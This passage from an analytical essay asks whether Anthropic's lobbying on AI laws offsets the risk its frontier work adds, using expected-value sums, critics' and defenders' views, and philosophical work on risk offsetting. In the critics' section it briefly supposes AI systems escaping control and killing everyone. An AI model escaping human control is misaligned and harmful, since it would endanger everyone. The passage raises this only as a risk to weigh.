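### When influence makes the law weaker

The left side has been positive so far, but it can become negative if Anthropic's advocacy weakens the law. That influence would then add to the harm of the acceleration.

An amendment can reduce a bill's expected benefit even if it makes the bill more likely to pass. Suppose a bill would remove 2 points of risk and has a 40 percent chance of becoming law, so on average it removes 0.8 points. A developer asks for changes that reduce the bill's effect to 1.5 points. The changes are worth making if they raise its chance of passing to 60 percent, which brings the average to 0.9, but not if they raise it only to 50 percent, which brings the average down to 0.75. There is little sign that Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 raised that bill's chances at all.

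Proposing a weak bill can also do harm if it displaces a strong one. Suppose a strong bill would remove 2 points of risk and a weak one 1 point, and that Anthropic, by circulating the weak version, moves 20 percentage points of probability from the strong bill to the weak one. That changes the risk removed by 0.2 × (1 − 2) = −0.2 points. With s = 0.5, the left side is −0.1. Adding the 0.2 points from a month of acceleration, Anthropic would have increased risk by 0.3 points.

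Hashim feared something like this when the draft bill leaked. He argued that Congress was more open to AI regulation than ever, and that a weak law passed then could block stronger ones later. Nothing suggests this has happened.

Preemption can make R negative. If a federal law removes 0.5 points of risk but overrides state laws that would have removed 0.8, it adds 0.3 points of risk on net, and everyone who helps pass it contributes to that increase.

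Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude to competitors and to China has held back cooperation on safety between companies and between countries. If that is right, Anthropic used some of the influence it gained in ways that made a joint slowdown harder, and this harm would not show up in a review of legislation.

### What defenders and critics conclude

Amodei defended the record most fully in his long reply to Calvin on X about state laws and the draft bill, which Mowshowitz reprinted on 27 October. He listed things Anthropic had done at a commercial cost, including its support for SB 53 and export controls, its safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the release of Mythos, its dispute with the Department of War, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list. In his November essay, he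 described Anthropic's founding idea as the broader claim that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

The costs are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it has reduced the risk, because a company can give up a lot of money for something that hardly helps. For example, refusing Chinese-owned customers cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody has shown how much it slowed Chinese developers. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. He also thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

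Mikhail Samin, a persistent critic on LessWrong, rejects the comparison with worse companies. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI would have. He also denies that such AI is inevitable, and thinks wider public knowledge of the danger could change what companies are able to do. His question is strong if every developer's AI would be equally deadly, but it matters who builds it first if Anthropic's models are even somewhat less likely to escape control.

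Samin has also argued that people should not trust Anthropic. He says its leaders let early investors and staff believe that it would not push the frontier, quietly weakened its safety promises and lobbied against strong regulation. Some of this is well supported, since the company did move to the frontier, drop its promise on training and ask for a weaker SB 1047. But people can change their minds without having lied, and Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal suggests that it doesn't always oppose strong rules. Karpf doubts that anyone can read Amodei neutrally, because those who already trust him will see responsible leadership and everyone else will see salesmanship.

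Anthropic has already done harm by accelerating AI, while most of the possible benefit of its policy advocacy, such as a strong federal law or an industry-wide slowdown, still lies ahead. Counting that benefit now means trusting Anthropic to keep pressing for it when doing so becomes expensive.

Coxon's criticism was narrower than his most famous phrases suggest. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He left two months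 before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to criticise the company and had no financial reason to praise it.

Zarkesh explains how that paranoia might last. If Anthropic works at the frontier because it trusts nobody else there, every sign of good faith from a rival weakens the case for its work. Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs normally keep private. Companies could use such figures to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh sees the disclosure as a gesture of goodwill, but accepts that OpenAI may also prefer a measure that suits it. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its work with politicians and its warnings about AI, but still finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify.

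In October 2026 Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He says no country or company is ready to build advanced AI safely, so he rejects both the argument that America must build it before China and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time "even while the companies ask for it". If he is right about governments, Δp × R is close to zero for every law that matters, and the offset argument fails however sincere Anthropic is.

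He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Benton describes the dilemma this creates for safety researchers, who can either leave and let less conscientious people replace them or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm. Bengio has an interest in the matter because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which has more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. But that funding also makes his advice more realistic, because it gives researchers who leave somewhere to go.

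### Whether anyone may offset a risk to other people

Even if the break-even condition holds and Anthropic has made the world safer overall, it might still have wronged the people it put in danger without their consent. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in climate ethics, where someone takes a flight and then pays to offset the emissions.

Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when an action that reduces risk can make up for one that would otherwise be too dangerous. In their example, motorboats on a river release a toxin that causes cancer downstream. One boater also runs a machine that removes the same amount of toxin from the water. They call this sequestering, and think it can make the trip permissible. A second boater pays a neighbour to cancel his trip, then goes boating in his place. They call this forestalling, and think the trip is still wrong, even though in both cases the river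 is no more toxic than if the boater had done nothing.

Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out three of the tests behind these verdicts. Each compares the risk people end up facing with a different baseline:

- The Standard Baseline is the risk they would have faced if the person had taken neither action.
- The Moralized Baseline is the risk they would have faced if the person had done only what they already had a duty to do.
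- The Attributional Baseline is the risk they would have faced if the person had taken neither action and the people they stopped had not imposed any risk either.

A person must pass every test. The break-even condition is roughly the first of them, so meeting it would not be enough.

The Moralized Baseline excludes part of Anthropic's record, because actions Anthropic was already obliged to take can't count as offsets. If a town pays a boater to clean the river, the boater can't count the cleaning as an offset for a later trip. Likewise, Anthropic can't count publishing a safety plan when the law requires it. Anthropic arguably also had a duty to tell the Senate what its biological tests had found, whatever else it did. Someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity may also have a duty to support good laws to prevent that, in which case even less of the advocacy counts.

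The Attributional Baseline is more damaging. A law that stops OpenAI or Google from releasing a dangerous model prevents other people from imposing a risk, just as paying Ned does, so Barry and Cullity would give Anthropic no credit for it. Paying for vaccines or repairing vulnerable software would be more like taking toxin out of the river, but Anthropic's advocacy has mostly aimed to restrain AI developers and chip buyers.

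Berkey thinks this test is too strict. In one of his cases, the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100 by going out. The boater could spend $100 to extract 100 units, but Ned would still go out, leaving 1,100. Or the boater could spend $50 to extract 50 units and pay Ned the other $50 to stay at home, leaving 1,050. Barry and Cullity's view permits only the first plan, although the second is better for the people downstream. Berkey proposes that a boater must spend at least as much as full extraction would cost, and must use whatever mix of methods reduces the risk most.

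This would let Anthropic count its work on laws, but only under a condition it may not be able to meet. Berkey thinks it is wrong for anyone to go boating if no extraction machine exists, and nobody knows how to remove a month's worth of AI risk from the world. He also argues that one person's wrongful plans should not make it easier for others to justify their own dangerous acts. Anthropic uses its rivals' plans in just that way when it assumes that powerful AI is coming "regardless".

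Anthropic's best reply uses an exception Berkey allows. To stop a murder, a bystander may use force that would normally be wrong, because the victim's interests justify it. Anthropic could say that it builds AI to protect the public from less careful developers, so it is more like the bystander than like someone boating for fun. But the bystander may use only necessary and proportionate force, so this defense again depends partly on whether Anthropic needed frontier models to have its influence. Unlike the bystander, the company and its founders also gain a great deal from what they do.

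Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, add that an offset has to help the same people whom the risk threatens. A boater who pollutes one river and cleans another has not made it up to the people on the first. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, since a catastrophe from the acceleration would threaten everyone, including the people the law would protect.

The analogy with carbon offsetting is weaker on timing. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, so trees planted a year late can still prevent almost all of the harm. Barry and Cullity calculate that offsetting a lifetime of emissions a year late leaves about a thousandth of the expected harm in place, or about four hours of lost life instead of six months. With AI, Amodei expects the critical period within a few years, so a law that arrives two years after the acceleration could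 miss much or all of the danger.

*Carbon Offsetting* (2024) rejects the whole approach, arguing that causing harm and offsetting it is never equivalent to not causing it, and that the net result isn't all that matters. That seems too strong when the harm is a risk of extinction. If Anthropic has made everyone more likely to survive, people have good reason to be glad it exists, even if it should have found a safer way to do so.

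Barry and Cullity judge a risky act by the evidence a person should have had at the time, not by how it turned out. By that standard, a strong federal law in 2027 would not by itself justify what Anthropic did in 2024. The company would need to have had good grounds then to expect its influence to outweigh the danger, and that was the year it asked California for a weaker bill.
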